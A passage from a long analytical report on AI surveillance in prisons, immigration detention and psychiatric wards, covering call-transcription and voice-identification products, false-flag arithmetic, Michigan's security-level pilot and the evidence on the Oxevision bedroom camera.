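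The people missing from the survey are a more serious problem. Almost 40% of eligible prisoners refused to take part. The weighting adjusts for age, sentence length and similar facts, but it cannot adjust for whether fear made people refuse. Interviewers also excluded 534 people who were mentally or physically unable to answer, and the Bureau dropped one prison because most of its inmates were too mentally ill to consent. Such exclusions would leave hardly anyone to interview in a dementia unit.

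Estimates from small institutions are also imprecise. At Pontiac Correctional Center in Illinois, 63 prisoners completed the survey, and the estimated rate was 15.9%, with a plausible range of 8% to 29%. For a care home with 40 residents, the estimate would be far less precise, so a survey would have to pool many homes that use the same product. It could also ask only about things residents can notice, which rules out a hidden risk score.

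### Complaints that travel on a vendor's tablet

Prisoners increasingly write on tablets that a private company supplies and the prison monitors. In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington published three papers that bear on this. For *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 former prisoners and five relatives of prisoners in the Puget Sound area. They recruited participants through advocacy groups and personal contacts, so people with bad experiences may be over-represented.

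The participants described messages that sat in the mailroom for days or never arrived, sometimes without notice to the sender. One woman said that officers had rejected a message as obscene when it only asked her husband to call her. A message cost 50 cents, while prison jobs paid about 20 cents an hour. A man who complained after losing contact with his family found that he could not appeal. Another participant said that an officer who disliked a prisoner could retaliate by listening to more of his calls, and the prisoner might never detect it. Eiger and colleagues say that much of this happens because the company's customer is the prison.

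*Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* (Eiger, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 122 products from 53 companies at an American prison trade fair. Most companies that sell messaging and phone services to prisons also sell tools for analysing what prisoners say on them. One such tool, Verus, flagged calls in which people discussed detention facilities covering up COVID-19 outbreaks. The callers were describing harm inside these facilities, and the software passed their words to the staff of such facilities as a possible threat.

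Another product, a chatbot called Aida, interviews prisoners about matters such as housing and work placements. Its maker says that prisoners open up more to it than to staff. The Bureau's survey is based on a similar idea, that people are more open with a machine, but the prison does not see the survey answers, while Aida gives staff a full transcript.

UW News' *Q&A* (2026) describes the third paper, based on workshops with people who had recently left prison. Some had last used a pager before their sentence and could not complete basic online forms. Prisoners who have been inside for decades may have the same trouble with an on-screen complaint form.

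The interviews covered everyday messages more than formal grievances, so what happens to a grievance filed on a tablet must partly be inferred. Filing on a tablet could easily be better than filing on paper. A tablet can record when each grievance was filed, issue a receipt and warn the prisoner before a deadline, and an officer cannot tear up an electronic grievance. If Kyle Richards had been able to file electronically, there might have been a record of whether he did. Inspectors could also count grievances by subject without searching paper files.

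Sending grievances through the same channel as everything else creates risks. If the software holds a grievance for review as it holds a message, a prisoner with 20 days to file could lose several of them and, under the exhaustion rule, perhaps his right to sue. If the screen freezes, he has to use the same screen to report the fault. A company that runs the form can also see complaints about its own product before anybody outside the prison does. If that company also supplies the monitoring software, a prisoner who writes that it misheard him may set off another alert.

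Rowe (2026), in *DOJ announces 'inmate tablets' despite California prison pornography scandal*, reported in July that the US Justice Department's new tablets will replace many paper processes in prisons. If grievances are among them, prisons could avoid the worst of these problems by exempting grievances from message screening, giving every prisoner a receipt, and keeping paper forms for anyone who wants them. US rules on prison rape already require each prison to offer at least one way of reporting abuse to an outside body, which must let the prisoner remain anonymous on request. A tablet that identifies its user at login would need a separate, unmonitored line to meet that requirement.

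## AI in prisons and detention: records of deployed systems

A prisoner who does not trust the tablet can phone a relative instead, but in many American prisons software will transcribe that call too. Prisons have recorded calls for decades, but staff never had time to play most of the recordings. Speech-to-text software has largely removed that limit. The best-documented system is Verus, from the Texas company LEO Technologies, also known as LeoTech. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* gives the company's own count of more than 250 facilities and 4.2 billion minutes of prisoners' communications.

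Outsiders know about Verus and its rivals mainly from advertising, purchasing documents and news reports. A contract is good evidence of what a prison service wanted and what it agreed to pay, but not of whether the product works. Reporters have found revealing documents but seldom get to test the software.

### From a phone call to a punishment

A prisoner starts a call by typing in a personal identification number (PIN), and the phone company connects and records the call. LeoTech's *Verus AI* describes how the Verus software then processes the recording. Verus collects the recording, and Amazon's speech recognition service transcribes it into text, which Verus can also translate. The software searches the text for words on a list, and a second tool suggests similar terms, including slang and misspellings. Language models search by meaning as well as by exact words, summarise hours of calls,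 and map who talks to whom. An investigator receives the leads and decides how to respond, which could mean searching a cell, bringing a disciplinary charge or calling the police.

A mistake at any step carries over to the next. If a prisoner says he will "call him tonight" and the software writes "kill him tonight", the search will correctly flag the transcript and give the investigator an alarming but false lead. Speech recognition also makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five companies, including Amazon, and found an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Those rates are out of date because the technology has improved a great deal, but a prison would still need to measure the gap on its own phone lines, where the sound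 is often poor.

Slang also causes errors, since a search for drug slang would flag "snow" in many January calls from Michigan that are about the weather. Language models should do better than a word list because they consider the rest of the conversation, but they also let a vendor search for something much vaguer than a word. Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the company's AI tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", as Scripps News reported. People contemplate many crimes that they never commit, especially when they are angry and talking to a relative, so it is unclear what would count as a correct flag. Securus had been testing the tool for about a year by then, but it gave the magazine no example of a crime that the new models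 had uncovered.

LEO Technologies stresses that investigators make every decision, but this protects prisoners only if the investigator plays the recording. An investigator who listened would hear "call him" straight away, while one who read only the transcript or summary would repeat the software's mistake. Reading is much faster than listening, and speed is one of the product's main selling points. If the system logged each time somebody played a call, an inspector could find out whether investigators usually listen or only read.

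Local jails are buying similar systems. WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reports that Michelle Woodfork, the sheriff who runs the New Orleans jail, signed a contract in August with Bancroft Global, whose AI will listen to prisoners' calls. Ten men had escaped from the jail the year before. Woodfork hopes to learn about criminal networks and catch deputies who smuggle in contraband. Catching corrupt deputies could also help prisoners, who would take a considerable risk by reporting them.

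Call monitoring could also uncover abuse that nobody has formally reported. LeoTech's page for Texas public agencies, *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract*, offers near-real-time notices about crimes, mental health crises and matters under the Prison Rape Elimination Act. If a woman at FCI Dublin had told her sister on the phone about an officer, such a system might have found the call without her having to file anything. But an alert sent to the prison's managers would have reached a warden who was himself an abuser. Eiger and colleagues found that Verus has already passed on calls about COVID-19 cover-ups to detention staff as possible threats. Alerts about staff would be more useful to prisoners if they went to an investigator outside the prison.

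### Putting a name to a voice

In July 2026 LEO Technologies began selling Verus Voice AI, which is meant to identify callers by voice instead of relying on the PIN. According to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), the software monitors voice identities across calls and alerts staff when the speaker does not seem to match the PIN. Prisoners share and steal PINs, and some force others to hand them over, so an alert may help a victim of extortion. It may also get him into trouble, because it can show that another man used his account but not whether he agreed to it. To clear himself, he might have to inform on the man who threatened him.

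Human review is also a weaker safeguard for voice matching. An investigator can hear whether somebody said "kill", but may be no better than the software at judging whether two voices on bad phone lines belong to the same person. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* notes that a wrong match could affect disciplinary investigations, housing decisions and referrals for criminal investigation.

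The product can do much more than check PINs. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, noted that the press release emphasised safeguards and staff review, while the company's product page invited agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for matches. LeoTech also advertises voice identification across agencies. Another part of Verus uses CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, to add details about the person receiving a call. That person may be a prisoner's grandmother whom nobody suspects of anything, and if she refuses the call, she cannot talk to her grandson.

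US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which holds people it is trying to deport, is considering something similar on a larger scale. In October 2026 it asked companies what they could supply. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance* (Kimery, 2026) describes a system that would combine voice biometrics, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees did. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that ICE wants to build voice profiles from millions of archived calls, including profiles of the people who answered them.

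A company asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, and ICE replied that it had not specified a period at this stage. The reply was among 133 answers to vendors that ICE posted on 27 October. A request for information comes early in the buying process, so ICE may end up buying something much smaller, or nothing. Whatever it buys, it is too late for people whose calls are already in the archive to avoid making them.

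### Who pays, and what callers know

The Federal Bureau of Prisons pays for Verus itself, under a five-year contract worth more than $106 million. In many other places, prisoners and their families pay for monitoring through the price of calls. Phone companies used to give jails monitoring technology, which the Prison Policy Initiative, a campaigning research group, calls a kickback.

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which caps call prices, issued stricter rules, and phone companies and sheriffs objected. Prison Policy Initiative's *Phones archives* recounts that the FCC then suspended its ruling and calculated new caps, which include all "safety and security" costs, such as call monitoring, and an extra facility fee of two cents a minute. The companies had argued that the 2024 rules made monitoring unprofitable, but neither they nor the FCC published data to support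 this. The fee alone can add 30 cents to a 15-minute call, which is an hour and a half's pay at the prison wage that Eiger and colleagues' participants described.

Families who pay for the monitoring have no say in it. If they dislike it, they cannot switch to another phone company, because the prison chooses one for everybody.

Callers usually hear a recorded warning that staff may monitor and record the call. They would be unlikely to guess from it that a company might also make a profile of their voice or train an AI model on what they say. Bianca Tylek, who runs the campaign group Worth Rises, told MIT Technology Review that prisoners' agreement amounts to "coercive consent", because they have no other way to talk to their families.

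### Calls to lawyers

Prisons are not supposed to record prisoners' calls to their lawyers. The phone system usually excludes these calls by checking a list of lawyers' numbers. If a lawyer's number changes or a clerk mistypes it, the system records the call like any other. In 2015 the Intercept analysed more than 70 million leaked Securus call records and found at least 14,000 recorded calls to lawyers. Securus replied that it had no evidence of recordings made without the callers' knowledge and consent.

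A coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) later asked federal and New York authorities to investigate AI monitoring of calls. EPIC alleged that AI surveillance in New York prisons and jails had illegally recorded and transcribed calls between lawyers and clients. These accusations come from opponents, but a system that depends on lists of phone numbers has probably made this mistake at least once.

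Transcription makes the mistaken recording of calls between prisoners and their lawyers more harmful. A recording that nobody plays does little damage, but a transcript can turn up whenever an investigator searches for a co-defendant's name. The danger is greatest in local jails such as the one in New Orleans, where most people are awaiting trial and still planning their defence with their lawyers. A prisoner has almost no way to find out that such a call has been recorded and transcribed. Software could also recognise these calls, lock the transcripts and notify both the lawyer and the client.

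### Why most flags would be wrong

LEO Technologies' headline figures count minutes, calls and incidents, but don't include an error rate. A hypothetical example shows why error rates matter. Suppose a jail runs 100,000 calls through monitoring software, and 100 of them are about a crime. If the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags 90 calls that are about a crime and 1,998 that are not.

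| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls about a crime | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other calls | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All calls | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, about 4%, are correct. There are so many innocent calls that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Catching every call about a crime would add only ten correct flags, but cutting false flags from 2% of innocent calls to 0.2% would raise the share of correct flags to about 31%.

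Even if only 4% of flagged calls are about a crime, the software would save the jail a lot of work. An investigator would have to play about 1,000 random calls to find one about a crime, but only about 23 flagged ones. At about four minutes a call, the average implied by LEO Technologies' totals, the listening would fall from around 6,700 hours to about 140. A flag therefore justifies playing the recording, but very little else. If the jail suspended a prisoner's phone access after every flag while it investigated, about 96 in 100 suspensions would be wrong.

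The errors may also fall mostly on certain people. Suppose that a fifth of the calls involve an accent the software often mishears, and that it wrongly flags 6% of those calls but only 1% of the rest. The jail still gets about 2,000 false flags, but 60% of them come from that fifth of the calls. The overall error rate would not show this, so a jail would have to calculate the rate for each group.

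Calls about crimes may be much rarer than in the example. LEO Technologies reports more than 33,000 "notable incidents" from over a billion calls, or roughly one per 30,000 calls. If relevant calls were that rare, fewer than two in every thousand flags from the example's software would be correct. This is only a rough guide to Verus, because one incident may involve many calls, investigators may have missed some incidents, and Verus's error rates may be lower than those invented for the example.

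### Michigan's security levels

A wrong security level affects a prisoner every day, whereas a wrong flag on a recorded call may have no effect once someone listens to it. Michigan, which has about 32,000 prisoners, sorts its general prison population into security Levels I, II, IV and V (there is no Level III). Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, explains that the level helps determine how freely a prisoner can move, how closely staff supervise him and what he can do with his time. Prisoners at lower levels can have more access to vocational training and higher education.

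In 2025 Michigan brought in Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prison services, to help develop a new way of assigning levels. The state planned to begin a pilot at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The current system relies on information that staff collect at scheduled intervals, while the new one would analyse data continually. A prisoner whose behaviour has improved might not have to wait for his next scheduled review, but a mistaken entry in his file could also count against him before he hears about it.

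Officials expect the new system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright notes that the public announcement does not explain how they calculated this. The figure could mean different things. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent in the coming year, and the old system puts 100 prisoners in the highest risk group, including 20 of the 50. If "30% more accurate" means that the new system finds 30% more of the violent prisoners, it finds 26, and the other 74 people in the top group will not be violent. If it means that the new system makes 30% fewer mistakes, counting both people wrongly included and people missed, it finds 36 or 37. It cannot mean that the new system classifies 30% more prisoners correctly, because the old system already classifies 890 of the 1,000 correctly.

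The pilot may not settle the matter either, because a prisoner's security level changes the behaviour it is meant to predict. A man under close supervision at Level V has fewer opportunities to attack anyone, so if he stays peaceful, the prediction may have been wrong or the supervision may have worked. Michigan could partly solve this problem by calculating both the old and new scores for everyone for a few months, keeping the new ones from staff, and then checking which predicted violence better.

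Comparing violence before and after the pilot would be much less informative, because Michigan is also making other changes. The Michigan Department of Corrections (2026) credits new mail rules and package scanners with promising results against contraband. If assaults fall next year, nobody will be able to tell from the total how much the classification system contributed.

Placing a prisoner at too low a security level also draws much more attention than placing him at too high a level. If a prisoner in low security assaults and injures an officer, the state investigates and the officers' union asks why he was there. Michigan's prison officers' union has already complained that the state too often holds dangerous prisoners in lower-security housing, according to CBS News. A peaceful prisoner can spend two years at too high a level and miss a welding course without any report recording the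 placement as an error. If officials adjust the system mainly in response to the mistakes they hear about, they will tend to make it stricter.

A prisoner could correct some of this if he could see what his score was based on and challenge it. Cartwright lists several things Michigan had not explained, including what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the state will check for bias. Cartwright also describes no way for a prisoner to see or contest the result. Michigan prisoners can file grievances, but it is hard for a prisoner to write one about a score if he doesn't know what went into it. Michigan could at least give each prisoner a printed list, in plain words, of the facts behind his level. He could then point out errors, such as a record that puts him in a fight on a day he was in hospital.

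The classification tool may not be AI. The state says it uses historical data, while Recidiviz uses the term AI for its wider platform. The distinction matters little to the prisoners, because simple tools can also be wrong. The Dutch probation service's OXREC had a simple published formula and still gave people wrong scores for years.

Software of this kind can also find people whom the system has treated too harshly. Recidiviz advertises tools that identify people eligible for reclassification or release, which could help a prisoner who is overdue for a lower level and does not know he could ask for it. Michigan could publish how many prisoners the pilot moves down and how many it moves up.

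### Cameras that interpret behaviour

LEO Technologies has also launched Verus Vision AI, which analyses video from a prison's existing cameras. According to Biometric Update, the company says the system can count prisoners, recognise them by face or walk, and detect fights, falls, crowds and isolated people. The company also says the system can recognise facial expressions that mean an attack is about to happen, and visible signs of suicidal thoughts or severe depression.

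Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An inspector could compare a system's count with their own, or stage a fall to see whether the system detects it. Facial expressions are less reliable evidence. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that people often do not make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and may make it when they feel something else. Attacks are also rare compared with the number of faces a camera records, so false alarms would probably far outnumber real ones, as with phone calls.

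The system also tracks who spends time with whom to map relationships and possible threats. Men who meet every day to pray may look much like a group planning something. A prisoner who avoids everyone for fear of being linked to the wrong people could instead set off an alert for isolation.

The company's main argument for the cameras is that they save staff time. Prisons count their prisoners five to 11 times a day, and the company estimates that American institutions spend 62.7 million staff hours a year on counting and monitoring, at a cost of more than $1.5 billion. It projects that automation could recover 37.6 million of those hours, worth more than $627 million. The two estimates imply different hourly costs, about $24 for the first and $17 for the second. Even if the hours are right, prisoners benefit only if managers use them for medical escorts and classes, as the company suggests,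 rather than cutting jobs.

### The operators' case

Prison managers have serious reasons to want help. According to figures Michigan cites, assaults on prison staff in the United States rose by 77% from 2019 to 2024, and assaults between prisoners rose by 54%. CBS News reports that in Michigan, assaults on prison employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527. Most of the recorded victims were prisoners, who cannot move somewhere safer. Suicide has long been a leading cause of death in American jails, and an officer responsible for dozens of cells cannot watch everyone.

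The case for trying the technology is much stronger than the published evidence that it works. LeoTech says that flagging worrying language supports suicide prevention and allows timely intervention, and it quotes a former head of Alabama's prisons who called its alerts on PIN abuse "a true game changer". The company does not say there how many suicides this flagging prevented. Even a count of interventions would not show that, because staff might have found some of those prisoners anyway, through a cellmate or a worried call from home.

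False alarms about suicide also do harm. American jails often respond to a suspected risk by putting the person alone in a bare cell, in a special smock. A prisoner who has been through that because of something he told his mother will probably not tell her again, and the software will have one less sign to detect. If the response were a conversation with a nurse, a false alarm would do little harm and prisoners would have less reason to hide how they felt.

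The Federal Bureau of Prisons could test Verus with a randomised trial, as Alsan and Yang did with 46 jails to learn how accreditation affected prisoners' health. The Bureau has about 120 institutions. It could introduce the alerts at a randomly chosen half of them first and compare the two halves after a year. There might be too few suicides in a year to give a clear answer, but assaults are common enough to compare, and so is isolation after an alert, which could be measured in hours.

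## Evaluations of AI monitoring on psychiatric wards

Nobody has run a randomised trial of AI monitoring on psychiatric wards either, but several hospitals have counted incidents before and after installing it. Nearly all of this research concerns Oxevision, the bedroom camera system that Miss B complained about. Oxevision was renamed LIO in 2025, but most studies use the old name and call its maker Oxehealth.

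### How Oxevision works

Oxevision uses an infrared-sensitive camera on the bedroom wall and software that interprets the picture. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff use it from a screen in the nurses' station or a tablet. While measuring a patient's pulse and breathing rate, a nurse can view up to 15 seconds of video. Systems of this kind estimate breathing from small chest movements, and pulse from tiny changes in the light that skin reflects as blood flows through it.

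The software also tracks where the patient is and alerts staff if, for example, the patient gets out of bed or spends unusually long in the bathroom. After an alert, staff can view up to 15 seconds of blurred video. Hospitals' rules on clear video vary. At Broadmoor, a high-secure psychiatric hospital in southern England, staff needed express permission to see it (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023, *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*).

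Patients have had more trouble finding out what the system keeps. Dewa and colleagues write that it stores encrypted video for up to 24 hours and then overwrites it. But NSUN reports that the company first conceded at a Lampard Inquiry hearing in October 2025 that the system records. A nurse who sees only short clips could honestly tell a patient that nobody watches all the time, but would be wrong to conclude that the camera is not recording.

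### The main ward studies

Three of the best-known studies took place at one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership. The Lampard Inquiry asked Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, to review 45 papers, and they discussed the three studies in their evidence (2026). The table combines their account with figures from Oxehealth's *Oxevision Evidence* and from Griffiths and colleagues.

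| Wards with the system | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| One men's psychiatric intensive care ward, 12 bedrooms | 12 months before, 12 months after | 37% fewer assaults |
| Two dementia wards, 12 bedrooms | 12 months before, 22 months after | 48% fewer night-time falls in bedrooms; 68% fewer resulting visits to emergency departments |
| Two acute wards, 42 beds | Before and after, alongside two wards without the system | 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the other two wards |

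The intensive care study covered only 31 patients, so the arrival or discharge of one or two violent men could have changed the result. Assaults in bedrooms, where the camera was, did not fall by a statistically significant amount. In the dementia study, falls of moderate severity dropped from seven to one, but Oxehealth itself describes these numbers as too small for a significance test.

Neither study had comparison wards, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the results (confounding). In the dementia study, hours of one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with one patient, fell by 71%. The hospital had changed its observation policy during the study, so the researchers did not analyse the reduction further. Oxehealth's page still lists the 71%, along with associated savings of $194,843 a year for a 16-bed unit. By contrast, a company report on ten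 wards in London, summarised on the website of the trust that runs them (CNWL, 2023), acknowledges that several other projects the trust was running to reduce assaults and falls could have contributed to the results.

### Two wards compared with two

The self-harm study has the strongest design of the three because it included comparison wards. In *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (2023), Ndebele, Wright and colleagues compared a 22-bed women's ward and a 20-bed men's ward that used the system with two acute wards that did not. They chose the comparison wards because their patients, size and ways of working were similar.

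Self-harm in bedrooms fell by 22% on the two wards with the system, but the change was not statistically significant, and the range of plausible values included an increase. On the comparison wards it rose by about 39%, a figure calculated from the published percentages. The study therefore assumes that, without the cameras, the two wards with the system would have had 139 incidents for every 100 before. They had 78, which is 44% fewer.

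Chua argued in a later editorial that this calculation exaggerates the benefit, and Donnelly and Christodoulou called the criticism fair. With only two comparison wards, nobody knows why self-harm rose there, and that rise accounts for much of the 44%. The method is standard, and Donnelly pointed out that a 22% fall elsewhere would be more impressive if self-harm had risen on dozens of comparison wards.

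One patient can greatly change a ward's self-harm rate. Suppose a ward records 40 incidents in a year, 15 of them involving the same patient. When she goes home, the rate may fall by more than a third even if nothing else changes. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, found this kind of problem in an analysis of self-harm at several trusts. The researchers behind the analysis had acknowledged that rates varied greatly between patients, particularly on one comparison ward.

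Even with random assignment, a study of four wards would be too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. There are only six ways to choose two wards out of four, so even if the system had no effect, a random draw would give it to the two wards that were going to improve most one time in six. Researchers usually want the probability of such a chance result to be below one in twenty. The wards in this study were not chosen at random, so they may also have differed in whatever led the trust to install cameras on two of them first.

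### What the reviews concluded

Griffiths and colleagues searched for studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards up to September 2024 and found 32, including nine of Oxevision. Seven of the nine measured its effects. The reviewers rated all seven low quality and found conflicts of interest in every one, such as authors who worked for Oxevision's maker or funding from the company. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that surveillance technologies made wards safer or cheaper.

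A conflict of interest does not make a result wrong. Donnelly told the inquiry that many very good studies involve company employees, but that certain protections help. For example, researchers can publish their analysis plan before they see the data, and give the data to an analyst who does not know which group had the product. Readers also need to know about the conflict. A journal retracted a 2023 paper on Oxevision by Kekic and colleagues because they had not declared in the conflict-of-interest section that some of them worked for Oxehealth. The manuscript listed their employer elsewhere, but the journal hid that part from its reviewers. Kekic objected to the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

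In 2026 the group published a larger version, which pooled six trusts' incident reports on self-harm, falls, assaults, restraint and rapid tranquillisation (drugs given to calm a patient quickly). Kekic and colleagues reported a "promising association" with fewer incidents and called for better-controlled studies. Pooling helps with small samples but does not remove confounding from the underlying studies. Christodoulou added that the method assumed the system had the same effect everywhere, which nobody had tested. According to a critique that Stop Oxevision lists among its papers, four of the five measures showed no statistically significant association. The system may not affect those four measures, or the data may have been too sparse to show an effect.

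The patient-led campaign Stop Oxevision had already influenced the academic literature once. Griffiths and colleagues' review had pointed out the gap between the 22% and the 44% without naming a source for the argument. A few months later they published a correction (2025) that credited it to Stop Oxevision. The campaign had found a weakness in the main study of the camera's effectiveness, even though patients' complaints about a camera may be ignored.

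Other reviewers were similarly cautious. Health Technology Wales found only three sources on room-based monitoring in mental health wards, all by the same research team at the same trust. The consultancy SQW, in a rapid review for the Care Quality Commission, noted that much of the evidence came either from organisations with an interest in such systems or from campaigners against them.

Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that, overall, the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision on mental health wards. They found the system technically feasible and saw low to moderate support for the claim that it improves some safety outcomes. They did not find strong, independent evidence that it makes patients safer, that patients accept it or that it is worth the money. They treated the early studies as reasonable first steps, which is fair, since many useful treatments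 begin with small, uncontrolled studies. But hospitals bought Oxevision widely before anyone had done more rigorous studies.

### Where the savings come from

*Economic impact of a vision-based patient monitoring system*, by Buckley and colleagues (2024), estimates the system's costs and benefits on an average 16-bed acute ward. The system costs £29,457 a year, and the estimated benefits come to £122,891. About 84% of the benefits come from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, and about 10% from less self-harm. Without the saving on one-to-one observation, the remaining benefits would not cover the system's cost.

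The self-harm part of the model also depends on the disputed 44%. Buckley and colleagues start with 0.0094 incidents per occupied bed day, or about 49 a year on a ward that is 90% full. A 44% reduction would prevent about 22 incidents a year, and a 22% reduction would prevent about 11.

An earlier model, by Malcolm and colleagues, assumed that the system reduced one-to-one observation hours on acute wards by 20%, with a plausible range from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When they left one-to-one observation out of the calculation, the system no longer saved money.

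Fewer hours of observation may be good or bad for patients. Some hate having a stranger sit by the bed, but others talk to nobody else all evening. Griffiths and colleagues noted a tension in the studies, which describe the system as an addition to normal care but also project that it will cut costs. The models count a nurse's hour away from the patient as a saving, without subtracting anything for what the patient may lose.

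### Interviews at Broadmoor

Of the nine Oxevision studies, Griffiths and colleagues gave a high rating only to the one by Dewa and colleagues, which was also the only one without a conflict of interest. Dewa and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor between December 2022 and March 2023.

Most of the patients preferred the camera to physical checks. Staff looked through the bedroom window every 15 minutes, and patients said torches woke them at night. Some felt safer knowing someone might notice if they fell ill. Others disliked "big brother syndrome", and one man always changed his clothes in the bathroom. Another had believed staff could not see him in his room, and later realised they might have watched him pray. Patients and staff recalled a death that the system had not prevented, and one patient thought the man had been in a blind spot.

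Dewa and colleagues concluded that most staff and patients found the system acceptable, with reservations about privacy, and that better explanations could make it more so. Explanations may help a patient who imagines something worse than the truth. But the man who prayed had felt private because he did not know what the camera could see. NSUN argues that patients who feel reassured often overestimate what the technology can do. If so, a fuller explanation might make them less comfortable with it.

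The sample probably made the system look more acceptable than it was across the hospital. To be interviewed, patients had to speak fluent English, have the capacity to consent and pose little risk to the interviewers. They had spent nearly three years at Broadmoor on average, and none was on an admissions ward. However, the study found that the cameras caused the most paranoia and anxiety when people first arrived.

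In 2026 Porter and Edwards criticised the study in a comment called *Surveillance is not safety*, which Stop Oxevision lists among its papers. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) answered them point by point in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*. Porter and Edwards had said that the researchers did not seek ethical approval. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had sought it, but that the official decision tool had classed the project as an evaluation of an existing service rather than research. They added that everyone they interviewed had given informed consent.

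Porter and Edwards also objected that the paper misrepresented the system by reporting, without correction, that staff reassured patients the camera was not recording them all the time. Dewa and colleagues answered that they had to report what people told them. That is a good reason to include the remark, but they could also have told readers whether it was true. Patients based their views of the camera partly on such reassurances, so whether these were accurate affects how to read the finding that patients accepted it.

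The remaining dispute is about future research. Dewa and colleagues deny recommending a trial in which Oxevision would replace in-person checks, and say they suggested a pilot comparing the system with and without those checks. The two proposals seem much the same, because patients in the group without checks would have the camera instead. Such a pilot could still be worth running, given how badly the checks disturbed sleep, but only with close supervision and a rule for stopping early.

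### What a count of alerts can show

The company's most striking figures are still the 935 ligature incidents and 436 episodes of self-harm that its system flagged on EPUT's wards. If the flags were accurate, staff received many warnings about patients in serious danger. In October 2026 the company still said the system had helped staff respond to incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. That claim is more modest and more plausible than saying the system prevented incidents.

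An incident has already begun when the system flags it, so a count of flagged incidents cannot show how many the system prevented. The system might have prevented injuries if it brought staff sooner. In a hypothetical example, a ward has 100 incidents in the year before it installs the system and 100 in the year after, 80 of which the system flags. The company could truthfully advertise the 80, but if nurses would have found 60 of them in time on their usual rounds, the system could have made a difference to at most 20.

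The total also leaves out the incidents that the system missed and, as with flagged phone calls in prisons, the false alarms. It would grow if more wards installed the cameras or if patients became more unwell. A more informative evaluation would compare the time from alert to arrival with the time staff took to find similar incidents on wards without the system.

Studies that compare incident reports can also understate the benefit of cameras. Cameras that reveal self-harm staff used to miss will raise the count of incidents, just as better reporting raised the count of allegations in American prisons. These studies can overstate the benefit if staff rely on the screen and visit less often, because staff may then fail to notice incidents that the software also misses, and the ward will seem safer. The self-harm study in Coventry used routine incident reports, so either error could have affected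 it.

### A trial that could settle the question

Donnelly and Christodoulou told the Lampard Inquiry that a randomised trial of Oxevision is possible, and Buckley and colleagues had recommended one that would randomise whole wards. Randomising bedrooms would be cheaper, but the same nurses would look after patients in rooms with and without cameras. If alerts on the nurses' tablet drew them to the rooms with cameras, patients in the other rooms might get less attention, which would make the system look better than it was.

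The trial would have to be far larger than the Coventry study. The economic model implies 49 incidents a year on an average ward. If the standard deviation between wards is half that (an invented figure), a standard formula gives about 16 wards in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 44% reduction in one year, and about 72 for a 22% reduction. Using each ward's earlier rates as a baseline could reduce these numbers. Offering comparison wards the system a year later, if the results are good, might persuade more hospitals to take part.

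Patients would need a real right to refuse. In the Coventry self-harm study, the consent rate was 67% on the women's ward and 76% on the men's, including patients for whom a relative or doctor decided. The trial should compare everyone on the wards offered the system with everyone on the other wards. Comparing patients who agreed with those who refused would be misleading, since the most frightened might well refuse and might also be at greater risk of harming themselves. The trial should also publish the number of refusals as one of its results.

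A trial should count self-harm anywhere on the ward, because a patient who avoids the camera may harm herself elsewhere. Emergency department records would provide a measure of serious injury that doesn't rely on ward staff's own reports. Researchers from outside the trust should ask patients about fear, sleep and privacy, and preferably ask again after they have gone home, when they no longer depend on the staff. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if patients come to harm. Even a large trial would probably be too small to measure any effect on deaths.

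The hardest choice is whether to let wards with cameras cut the hours staff spend on checks and one-to-one observation. If all wards keep the same hours, the trial will show what the camera adds, but most of the financial case for buying it will no longer apply. If wards with cameras may cut hours, the trial will be closer to how a hospital might use the system, but a bad result could come from the camera or from the cuts. A trial could separate these effects by comparing three groups: ordinary care, ordinary care plus the camera, and the camera with fewer hours of observation. With 72 wards in each group, it would need 216 wards. At Buckley and colleagues' price, the system would cost about £4.2 million for the 144 wards that used it for a year, though many hospitals are already paying for it.

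## One monitoring system before an ombudsman and a public inquiry

Nobody ran a trial like that before Oxevision spread to half of England's mental health trusts. The cameras were already on bedroom walls when patients, and later bereaved families, began to object. Their objections have since reached NHS England, two regulators, an ombudsman and a public inquiry. The case therefore shows in unusual detail how long it can take patients to get a monitoring system changed.

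### Early warnings and two deaths

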